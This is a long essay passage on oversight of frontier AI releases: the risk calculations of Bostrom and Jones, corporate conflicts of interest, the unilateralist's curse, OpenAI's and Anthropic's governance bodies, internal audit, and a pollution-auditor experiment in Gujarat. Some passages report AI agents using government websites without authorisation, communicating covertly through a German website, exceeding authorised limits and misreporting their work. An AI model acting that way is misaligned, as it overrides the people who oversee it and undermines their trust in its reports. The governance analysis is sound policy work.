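This figure compares launching now with never launching, and it depends on an enormous benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give 33%. A reviewer who asks a company to wait is asking for a delay, not a permanent ban, so it is more useful to know how much risk a delay must remove to be worthwhile.

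We can answer this with the invented example by counting lives instead of dollars. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, as many as occur in 471 days at 170,000 deaths a day. Suppose, very generously to the company, that its system would end all death from the day of release, and that waiting would remove the extra 1% risk. About 5 million people would die during a one-month delay, but the delay would prevent 80 million expected deaths. During a two-year delay, about 124 million people would die, which is more than the delay would save.

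In Bostrom's more detailed models, the risk falls gradually as safety research advances. Launching at once is usually best when the initial risk is low, while a higher risk typically justifies a delay of a few years, or much longer if the risk is very high and safety research is slow. He favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His analysis considers only the interests of people who already exist. In an online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he cautions that the best timeline overall also depends on important factors he left out.

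In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs the risk of extinction from AI against economic growth. In his simplest model, people should keep using AI as long as the growth rate it brings, divided by the yearly chance of extinction, is greater than the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. That value is about 6 in the United States today. If AI brings 10% growth, people in the model should use it when the yearly risk is 1%, which gives a ratio of 10, but stop at once when the risk is 2%, which gives a ratio of 5.

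At a 1% annual risk, people should still stop eventually, because a year of life becomes more valuable as they get richer. How soon depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them. Under one standard assumption, Jones finds it best to continue for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under another, it is best to stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. Longer lives would justify more risk than greater wealth would, because a person who already has plenty of money may still value extra years highly.

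These calculations are a serious argument that early release could be right, even at a risk that sounds appalling, but a much weaker argument for leaving the decision to the company. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. Patients normally make that decision themselves, but here the company is the surgeon, and it both decides and earns $100 billion by operating early. A public body could also agree with Bostrom and Jones and choose early release.

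### What if the risk is only a guess?

Many people reject this argument because they think the 1% figure is speculative. Anyone can assign a 1% chance of extinction to an invention and get an expected loss of $80 trillion. Jones calls his own risk figures "completely made up". The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* adds that in debates about housing or war, hardly anyone would accept devastating costs now for the sake of effects in the very distant future, because nobody can predict those effects. If the true risk is 0.001%, everyone's expected loss falls to $80 billion, which is less than the company gains, so the company should release the system.

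The example counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on predicting the distant future. Alarming estimates also come from within the companies. Toner quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10–25%. His estimate is also a guess, and people who sell AI may have reasons to make it sound powerful. But a company that assumes the risk is negligible is guessing too. If nobody knows whether the risk is 1% or 0.001%, and the answer determines whether the release makes sense, better evidence is worth some delay.

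The sceptics have a stronger case against drastic measures. A rough guess can justify a month of outside testing much more easily than a ten-year ban, because the testing does less harm if the guess is wrong.

### Companies judge evidence that only they can see

People tend to reach the conclusions they stand to gain from, often without noticing. Frontier developers stand to gain from concluding that their models are safe enough to release, and they also hold most of the evidence, so outsiders usually can't tell if they judge it badly. Someone with no stake in the release should therefore see the evidence and judge it independently.

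Toner told the senators that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She said some companies do only as much safety work as staff can fit in before a set launch date, when they should base the date on the safety work needed. At the same hearing, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders said there had been long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4 (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He attached an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies complained that the companies had only weak obligations to tell governments what they knew about risks, and none to tell civil society.

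Both witnesses had left OpenAI unhappy with its leadership or direction, and they described the company as it was in 2024 or earlier. OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 is some evidence that it will give up time for safety. But a conflict of interest can do damage even in a well-meaning company. Suppose a model fails a safety test once in 200 tries, the failure might be a fault in the test, and the launch is on Thursday. An honest manager could decide that the test was at fault, but might have ordered another week of testing if the launch had been a month away. A company that promises to resist this pressure can later withdraw the promise.

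Outside reviewers know less about a model than a team that has worked with it for a year. In a two-week review, they may mistake a harmless quirk for a danger or overlook a real one. Giving them documents won't entirely remove this drawback. But outsiders know less partly because companies don't tell them more. Toner proposes licensing independent auditors, who could see confidential information without the company having to publish it. Some questions also require little familiarity with the model. Without knowing much about how OpenAI trained GPT-4, a competent security specialist could have discovered that hundreds of engineers were able to steal it.

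The company's staff can help a reviewer understand the model, but however expert they are, they still have a stake in what the reviewer concludes. That is a good reason to combine the company's knowledge with someone else's judgement, rather than to ignore the company.

### Five careful companies can still make one bad release

In 1859 a wealthy Australian landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two rabbits to hunt. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises even when everyone involved wants what is best for the world. If each member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for all of them. The larger the group,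 the more likely it is that somebody is far too optimistic.

The argument for outside involvement assumes that several developers can each release a dangerous kind of system, that one bad release is enough to cause harm, and that even careful developers sometimes make mistakes. If so, leaving each developer to decide alone will produce too many dangerous releases, so developers need a way of deciding that does not depend on the most optimistic of them.

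If each of *N* developers has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five developers and a 10% chance each, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With ten developers it is 65%, even though each developer's chance of error is still 10%.

The developers' mistakes are probably not independent, because they read the same research, use similar tests and hire from one another. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a flaw in a widely used test misleads all five at once, and that other mistakes are independent, with each developer's total chance of error still 10%. The results change a lot:

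| Who wrongly judges the system safe? | Independent mistakes | With a 5% chance of a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five | 41% | 28% |
| A majority | 0.9% | 5% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5% |

Shared mistakes make the unilateralist's curse milder, because one developer is less likely to act alone on a bad judgement, but they also make it far more likely that all the developers are wrong together. If the mistakes are independent, the developers could nearly eliminate the problem by voting among themselves. A vote won't reveal a mistake they all share, and neither will an outside reviewer who runs the same flawed test, so a reviewer adds most by using different methods.

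A more rational developer could reduce the problem without a vote. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a developer's decision to act matters only if all the others have decided against acting, and their reluctance is evidence that acting is a mistake. In the essay's example, 15 people each decide whether to write a possibly dangerous paper, and each person's impression of it is right 75% of the time. If they reason this way, a person with a favourable impression should write the paper only about 15% of the time.

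With those numbers, if the paper is harmful, the chance that somebody writes it is 99% when everyone trusts their own impression. Strategic reasoning lowers that only to about 43%, while a majority vote would lower it to below 2%.

A stronger objection, which Bostrom and colleagues admit, is that people who defied nearly everyone around them have often brought about progress. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another essay from the same forum, adds examples such as Harriet Tubman and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis. It argues that society already punishes dissent enough, and that people who want to prevent a specific harm should argue about that harm.

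This seems right about most of science and politics, where the world can usually correct a maverick's mistake, but it is less persuasive about a release that might be irreversible. Ellsberg's colleagues would probably have voted against the leak, but many people outside the government might have voted for it. His case may therefore be a stronger argument against letting a small circle of insiders decide than against collective decisions in general.

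The formula also shows the risk of giving too many people a veto. If five reviewers could each block a release, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one, they would block 41% of safe releases. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same curse in reverse. The argument therefore supports pooling judgements, but not letting any single reviewer block a release.

### What does a company owe the people it puts at risk?

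Even if a company had no conflict of interest and never made mistakes, and releasing its system was best for the world, some people would object that nobody gave it the right to risk their lives. Saunders told the Senate that when any organisation builds technology that imposes significant risks on everyone, the public and scientists must be involved in deciding how to reduce them.

One argument for giving outsiders a say starts from the moral premise that nobody may impose a grave risk on others without authority that those others have reason to accept. Its factual premise is that an AI company gets its authority from shareholders and customers, who are only some of the people at risk. If both premises hold, the company must get authority from somewhere else, though it is hard to decide what would count.

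Individual consent, which doctors need before they operate, would be the strictest standard, but it can't work for a risk to everyone. If each of 8 billion people had a veto and only a one-in-a-billion chance of using it, the chance that somebody did would still be above 99.9%. Blocking the release wouldn't meet the standard either, because people who die of a disease that the system could have cured didn't consent to waiting.

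A vote is more practical, but somebody has to decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three agents who can each carry out a project that would affect millions of people. Two are in favour, but nearly all the millions are against. A vote among the three would approve the project, though it might seem fairer to ask everyone. Counting only those able to act also leaves out people who could have developed the technology but decided it was a bad idea. In AI, this would exclude every company that chose not to compete because it was worried. Bostrom and colleagues also consider limiting the vote to people competent to judge, and they leave the choice open.

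Even a fair vote would let a majority impose a gamble on a minority, and people have good reasons to want different gambles. In Jones's model, the poor would accept a higher risk of extinction than the rich because they gain more from extra income. Under Bostrom's assumptions, a seriously ill person has more reason to hurry than a healthy child. But nobody can infer people's wishes from their circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom mentions that he is 58 and calls the case Bostrom and Amodei make for accelerating AI abhorrent.

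Elected representatives can decide for the public, so that everyone doesn't have to be asked about every release. Legislatures already decide how much risk power stations and airlines may impose, and voters can replace the legislators. But AI developers are concentrated in a few countries, and most of the people at risk can't vote there. The least demanding standard would require a company to give its reasons to a body that can question them. People in any country could read the answers, but they would have no power over the result.

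The best objection to giving outsiders a say is that companies and individuals put strangers at risk every day. Drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission, and ordinary life would stop if they had to. But drivers have to pass a test and follow speed limits, and pedestrians had some indirect say in those rules. An accident also harms a limited number of people. So what a company owes the public should probably depend on the size of the risk. Publishing its reasons may be enough for a modest improvement to an existing model, but it is hard to see how a board's approval, even if correct, could be enough for a release with a real chance of killing everyone.

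### Safe AGI would still give its owner power

Even if engineers solve the safety problem and AGI reliably does whatever its owner asks, a system that passes every test for loss of control could still give its owner great power. The owner could run a million copies of it as programmers, lobbyists and hackers, while everyone else had to hire people. If control of AGI gives its owner such power over others, and nobody should hold such power without checks, then who controls AGI is a public matter even when the system works perfectly. DeepMind's founders similarly argued to Google that no single company should control AI that powerful.

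On this view, an exclusive licence to AGI deserves scrutiny for the same reason as a monopoly over a country's water. The problem is in the contract, so testing the model would not reveal it.

One objection is that competition will limit the companies' power. If five companies have similar systems and sell access to anyone, none of them has much power over the public, and competition law can deal with the exceptions. This may well be true, depending on how far ahead the leading company is and whether it sells its best system or keeps it for internal use.

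A more troubling reply is that public control could concentrate power further. A government already has an army and a police force, and giving it AGI as well might be worse than leaving AGI with a company. The attempt to take control could itself be dangerous. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) compares rival developers and states to passengers who fight over a steering wheel and crash the car. Young fears that one state might even attack another because it believes the other is making progress.

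Young's remedy is a consortium whose members share their models' weights, register their training plans in advance and accept random audits. In Young's mathematical model, cooperation can last if sharing brings large enough benefits, verification takes few resources and punishments are credible. Young also assumes that an audit will detect 80% of the cheating targeted, but no real audit of AI companies has established such a figure. A consortium that pooled the best models would itself be very powerful, so it would need outside checks too.

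People outside the companies could have a say without taking over the AGI system. They could find out who has access to it, object to exclusive rights, or require several independent bodies to agree before certain uses. Concern about concentrated power is a reason to divide control, but a poor reason to move all of it from a chief executive to a president.

### Would review make the project look respectable?

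Some of the people most worried about AI reject outside review for the opposite reason to the companies. They think building superintelligence is so dangerous that the world should stop it, and that a review process implies the right safeguards could make it acceptable. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, comes close to this position. It calls for a globally coordinated halt and warns policymakers against any plan that needs the agreement of AI companies. It doesn't discuss audits, but the same worry applies to them. If a system meets a reviewer's agreed criteria, the company can advertise that it passed, and politicians may conclude that the problem is under control. But if nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, the criteria can't test for safety, and the pass will mislead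 people.

An outside review could easily lend credibility to a reckless project if the company chooses the reviewer and the reviewer can only make suggestions. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action Senate AI Roadmap* proposes a much stricter review. Developers would have to prove that an advanced system was suitable for release, and independent auditors could prohibit the release if they found a significant unresolved risk. If nobody knew how to show that a superintelligent system was safe, no developer could pass the review, which would in effect halt the release of such systems.

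A halt would also need outsiders with enough access to check that no company was secretly training a larger model. The same website says policymakers will need experts on chips and data centres, and on monitoring whether foreign developers comply. So people who want a halt have good reason to oppose weak review, but they will need many of the skills and powers that strong review would build.

### Expert review or public decision?

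The conflict of interest is the most direct reason for expert review, because reviewers should understand the evidence and not profit from the answer. A public vote would meet only the second requirement. The unilateralist's curse, taken alone, supports only a joint decision, which five developers could make without consulting anyone else. It becomes a reason for outside experts if developers share blind spots or commercial pressures, as they probably do.

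Concerns about legitimacy and concentration of power are reasons for the public to decide, usually through representatives. An expert can estimate that a release carries a 1% risk but has no special authority to say whether people should accept that risk in return for longer lives, or whether one company should own the result. The Future of Life Institute's proposal would leave part of this decision to auditors, since an auditor who can prohibit a release over a "significant" risk must decide how much risk is significant. A legislature could set that level in advance and leave auditors to judge whether a system exceeds it.

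The argument from imposed risk gives a strong reason to think that a company's own calculation leaves out most of the possible loss. A ban or a large tax on risky releases could also correct that, so the argument alone doesn't establish the need for expert review or a public decision. The further reason for expert review is that nobody knows the size of the risk, and the further reason for a public decision is that people disagree about how much risk the benefits are worth.

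## Can a company's own board and published promises do the job?

Frontier developers already have internal bodies that are supposed to restrain them, and several have published safety frameworks. If these checks work well, outside review may be unnecessary, because insiders know the models better and can act sooner. The best test of an internal check is a case where it conflicted with something the company wanted.

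### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and until October 2025 the nonprofit's board had full control of the business. The directors had to put the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity ahead of investors' interests. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned as chief executive in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

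The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run the company without the staff. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to get a chance to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The directors explained very little, so employees who might have sided with them had no way to judge whether they were right.

Altman's dismissal is only indirect evidence of whether a board can act as a safety check. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and that worries about product safety were not the cause, though OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. Still, a board that couldn't keep Altman out after dismissing him over honesty would probably have found it even harder to do so over a disputed safety test. The board also had trouble finding out what the company was doing. Helen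 Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation and leave the nonprofit as a minority shareholder that did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because OpenAI was a charity, and state attorneys general are responsible for making sure charities keep to their purposes. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), his office investigated for a year and a half and secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would put safety first.

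Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the December plan, goes through the concessions in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded in November 2025. The most important for safety are these:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's founding document puts the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit. On other questions it doesn't.
- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them. Investors can also dismiss a director if two-thirds of them agree.
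- The attorneys general can meet the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year. OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of any change that might weaken their oversight.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model.

The attorneys general can sue if OpenAI breaks these terms. Whitmer thinks shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company now also have a better chance of winning a suit if OpenAI sacrifices safety for profit. He considers the result much better than the December plan but "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been", because the nonprofit used to control everything and now controls mainly safety.

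The restructuring also gave the nonprofit Foundation a 26% stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion. If delaying a model cut the company's value by 2%, the Foundation would lose about $2.6 billion that it could have spent on good causes. Its directors wouldn't lose that money themselves, and they may well think that safety is worth the cost, but their organisation now has a financial reason to avoid delays.

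### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could only make recommendations to the full board when it was set up in May 2024, and Altman was one of its members, according to OpenAI (2024). That September, Altman left the committee and it gained the authority to delay launches until the company dealt with safety concerns, Fortune (2024) reported. The October 2025 agreements confirmed that the committee can require safeguards, including "halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own rules would allow the release.

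This power is easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. Employees who would have left OpenAI to follow Altman are unlikely to resign because a model comes out a month late. The power is also broad, since the committee may have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a safety or security issue.

The committee's resources were much weaker than its powers. In November 2025 it consisted of four part-time volunteers with no permanent staff:

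- Zico Kolter, the chair, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.
- Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora and the only director who voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat.
- Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command.
- Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and corporate director.

Everyone responsible for judging the company's releases, except Kolter, also sat on its board. Whitmer thought it would be a serious failure if four volunteers had to do this work without their own staff. The agreements entitle the nonprofit to information from the company and access to its employees, but using those rights requires people who know what to ask for and have time to read the answers.

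Without its own experts, the committee has to rely on the company's. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed its models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if OpenAI is right, the managers who want to launch a product may also decide how to organise and staff the teams whose findings the committee needs.

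In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the committee, bringing much more expertise in AI safety. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation says he attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer, so he is less tied to the company's decisions than most of his colleagues. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will now stay out of all model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI. This limits the conflict of interest, but the government loses his help with work he knows well.

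In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His subjective estimates of that risk were 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He thinks people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and he doesn't ask the public to trust the committee.

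### Has the committee ever said no?

In an interview with Fortune (2025), Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever had to halt or change a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

The Hugging Face attack, the training pause and the release of Astra should have given the committee plenty to do in the summer of 2026. But neither *Path to Astra* nor the safety overview that OpenAI published with the release mentions the committee. In a letter to Altman on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked when the committee had learned of the breaches, what part it played in the investigation, and whether OpenAI had ever rejected its recommendations.

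The committee may have insisted on the pause in private, or staff may know what it would refuse and never propose it. It may also have approved everything it has seen. People outside OpenAI would see much the same thing in each case, so the lack of any known refusal is weak evidence about how well the committee works.

The committee could make this easier to judge, without revealing technical secrets, by publishing how many releases it had reviewed, how many it had delayed and for how long. These numbers would show whether it ever uses its power, but they wouldn't prove that its decisions were right, since a committee could delay trivial releases to look strict.

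### What Musk v. OpenAI settled

If the people inside OpenAI fail to protect its mission, an outsider might try to enforce it in court. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued it in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust by abandoning the nonprofit's mission and had unjustly enriched themselves.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours to decide on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the time limit was three years and that the court dismissed both claims as untimely. The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it and said a substantial amount of evidence supported it, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

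According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. They also didn't decide whether Microsoft had helped it do so, or whether Musk had weakened his own case by trying to hire away OpenAI's employees for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. OpenAI's win therefore doesn't show that it had kept to its mission.

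Musk's case shows the difficulty of leaving enforcement to private lawsuits. A company can move away from its mission in many small steps, none of which seems worth suing over. By the time the overall change is obvious, it may be too late to sue over the early steps. Musk also had a competing AI company, which made it easy to doubt his motives even where his complaint might have had merit.

That leaves most of the enforcement to the two attorneys general. They have the agreements and the authority of their office, and California showed it was willing to go to court when it sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. But four meetings a year with senior staff are a slow way to supervise a company that released Astra 27 days after its first warning about it.

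### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to solve the problem by changing who chooses its directors. In September 2023 it described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic said this number would grow in stages to a majority of the board within four years. The trustees elect their own successors. Christiano was one of the first five, and left in 2024 to work for the US government.

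The trust has used this power to appoint directors such as Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Directors chosen by the trustees have less reason to please investors. But under the arrangement Anthropic described, the trustees don't vote on whether to train or release a model. If they thought a launch was reckless, they could replace directors, and the new directors could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This would probably take too long to stop a launch planned for the following week, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows how dismissing a chief executive can go wrong.

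Anthropic disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but in its 2023 announcement it didn't include the trust agreement or say how large the majority had to be. The size matters because a few loyal shareholders could protect the trust if a change required 95% of the votes, but if 70% were enough, the trustees would have to worry about upsetting the main investors and might avoid using their powers.

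### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The trust had little formal power over a decision in February 2026 that changed Anthropic's best-known safety promise. Since 2023, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed the company to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February and removed that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the old policy, the board could approve changes after consulting the trust, but it didn't need the trustees' consent.

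Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, because the least careful companies would then set the pace. This is a serious argument, because in the earlier example of five developers with independent mistakes, the chance of a dangerous release falls only from 41% to 34% if one drops out. That developer may also lose the money and advanced models it needs for safety research. In place of the promise, Anthropic offered more openness, including published safety roadmaps and regular reports on risk.

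Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told Time magazine he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Under the old policy, Anthropic was at least supposed to stop if the danger reached a certain point.

Critics can also reply that Anthropic knew it would have competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A company with a long lead loses little by pausing, so a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close and pausing would set the company back. The new policy removes the obligation in that situation. OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness, because it lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a competitor.

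A company needs to be able to revise its safety framework. People understood the risks poorly in 2023, and a policy fixed then would by now require some useless tests and leave out some important ones. The problem is that the company alone decides whether to keep a promise it finds inconvenient. Even if Anthropic was right about the effects of pausing alone, people who had relied on its promise had no say in the change. A company could fix this by agreeing that an outside body must approve any change that weakens its policy, while remaining free to make the policy stricter by itself.

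### Who the reviewers at Google and Meta answer to

Google and Meta have nothing quite like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's nonprofit. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council and a second council, led by its co-founder Shane Legg, that considers extreme risks from AGI. Both answer to Google. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, leaves the decision about a risky model to a leadership team inside Meta.

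Internal reviewers can find a fault early, persuade a manager to fix it and prevent harm that nobody outside the company hears about. But when senior executives disagree with them, they can usually appeal only to people who are even more responsible for the company's commercial success. At Meta, even the board offers limited protection, because Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who oppose him.

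### Auditors who report to the board

A board can't stop something it doesn't know about. Large companies in other industries often deal with this by setting up an internal audit team, which checks whether the company's risk management works and reports to the board instead of the chief executive. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies should do the same.

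He bases the argument on the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing up responsibility for risk. In an AI company it might work as follows:

1. The teams that build and sell a model are responsible for managing its risks.
2. Specialists in areas such as security and compliance help those teams and challenge their decisions.
3. Internal auditors, who don't take part in either kind of work, check both and tell the board what they find.

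For example, suppose the engineers say that every test computer is cut off from the internet, and the security team has approved the design. An internal auditor could pick 50 test computers and try to get online from each. If three connect, the board learns that the company's safeguards are weaker than its managers believe. The auditor can run this test without deciding how dangerous the model is, and the result reaches the board before managers can edit it.

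Such a team might have helped OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee before the Hugging Face attack. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who reportedly told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. It also cites outside researchers who believe OpenAI knew by June that its agents were using a German website to communicate. If these accounts are right, a team with its own access to incident records could have warned the committee before July. The committee may have heard about the incidents another way, but it had no staff of its own who were sure to report them.

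Schuett also suggests that internal auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a manager is hiding a failed test could then report it to someone who doesn't work for that manager and is allowed to see the evidence, which would be a much smaller step than going to a journalist.

Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. But well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, and checking invoices is much easier than checking whether an AI system hides its abilities. Schuett accepts that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. Internal audit also depends on the board's willingness to act, because directors who don't want to delay a launch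 may go ahead even after an auditor reports a serious problem.

### What insiders do better, and what they can't supply

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows how well internal checks can work. On 28 September 2026 the company said it was holding the model back because its own researchers had raised security concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised limits and for telling users what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* adds that the model was better than earlier ones at continuing with a task when it ran into difficulties, and that Jain described a trade-off between this and staying within limits.

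People who work with a model every day are best placed to notice that kind of trade-off. They can compare the model with earlier versions, look at how the company trained it and run another test the same afternoon. If a training run becomes dangerous, a manager with the right authority can stop it within minutes, while an outside reviewer would first have to convince somebody at the company. An internal body is probably the only kind that can respond in time to dangers that develop in hours.

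It's harder to say how much credit OpenAI's internal checks deserve. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had used government websites without authorisation. The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure to slow down. OpenAI might have held the model back anyway, but the case doesn't show what it would do if nobody were watching and a competitor were about to release something better.

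OpenAI also set the standard that the model failed to meet. If it had lowered that standard slightly and released the model, outsiders might never have known. An internal body can give the company a second opinion, but the public can't treat that opinion as independent, however honest the body's members are. The body also can't impose a penalty on behalf of the people a mistake would hurt, because its authority comes from the company or from a nonprofit that owns a large part of the company.

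OpenAI seems to accept some of this. In November 2026 it announced that four outside organisations would assess its models from inside the company, and it published protocols covering conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and the publication of findings. It has not published similar figures or findings from the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release that those organisations can only criticise.

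## What have other fields learned about independent reviewers?

Outsiders have only just begun reviewing AI companies from the inside, so there is little experience to show which arrangements work. Factories, physics laboratories, aircraft makers and banks have had various kinds of reviewers for much longer. Their experience helps with four questions: who should pay reviewers, whether reviewers should come from the field they review, whether a company's own staff can stand in for a regulator, and what happens to reviewers who spend years inside one company.

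### Gujarat changes who pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the report to the factory and the state regulator. An auditor who reported too much pollution could therefore lose a customer. As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw an auditor's certificate for false reporting.

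Audit prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed four things:

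- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the measurements.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

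To check the auditors' reports under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges take readings at some of the plants that had stayed in it. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of those plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

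The new system cut false reports of this kind by 80%, to about 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest people.

The factories also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary), with most of the reduction in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The way the regulator used its powers may explain why. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% when the plant was only slightly over. The researchers didn't vary the penalties, so they can't prove the connection, but honest reports seem to have changed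 behaviour mainly where a plant had a penalty to fear.

The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. The regulator was convinced enough to require random assignment across the state from 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the experimenters' own research network.

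An AI company that picks its own evaluators, and decides whether to invite them back, has much the same power over them as Gujarat's factories had over their auditors. But the remedy would be harder to apply to AI evaluations. The colleges measured the same chimneys in the same way as the auditors, so a large difference usually meant someone had made a mistake or lied. Two teams testing an AI model for dangerous abilities may honestly get different results because one found a better way to elicit them. A bonus for matching the other team would then reward evaluators for running only the standard tests.

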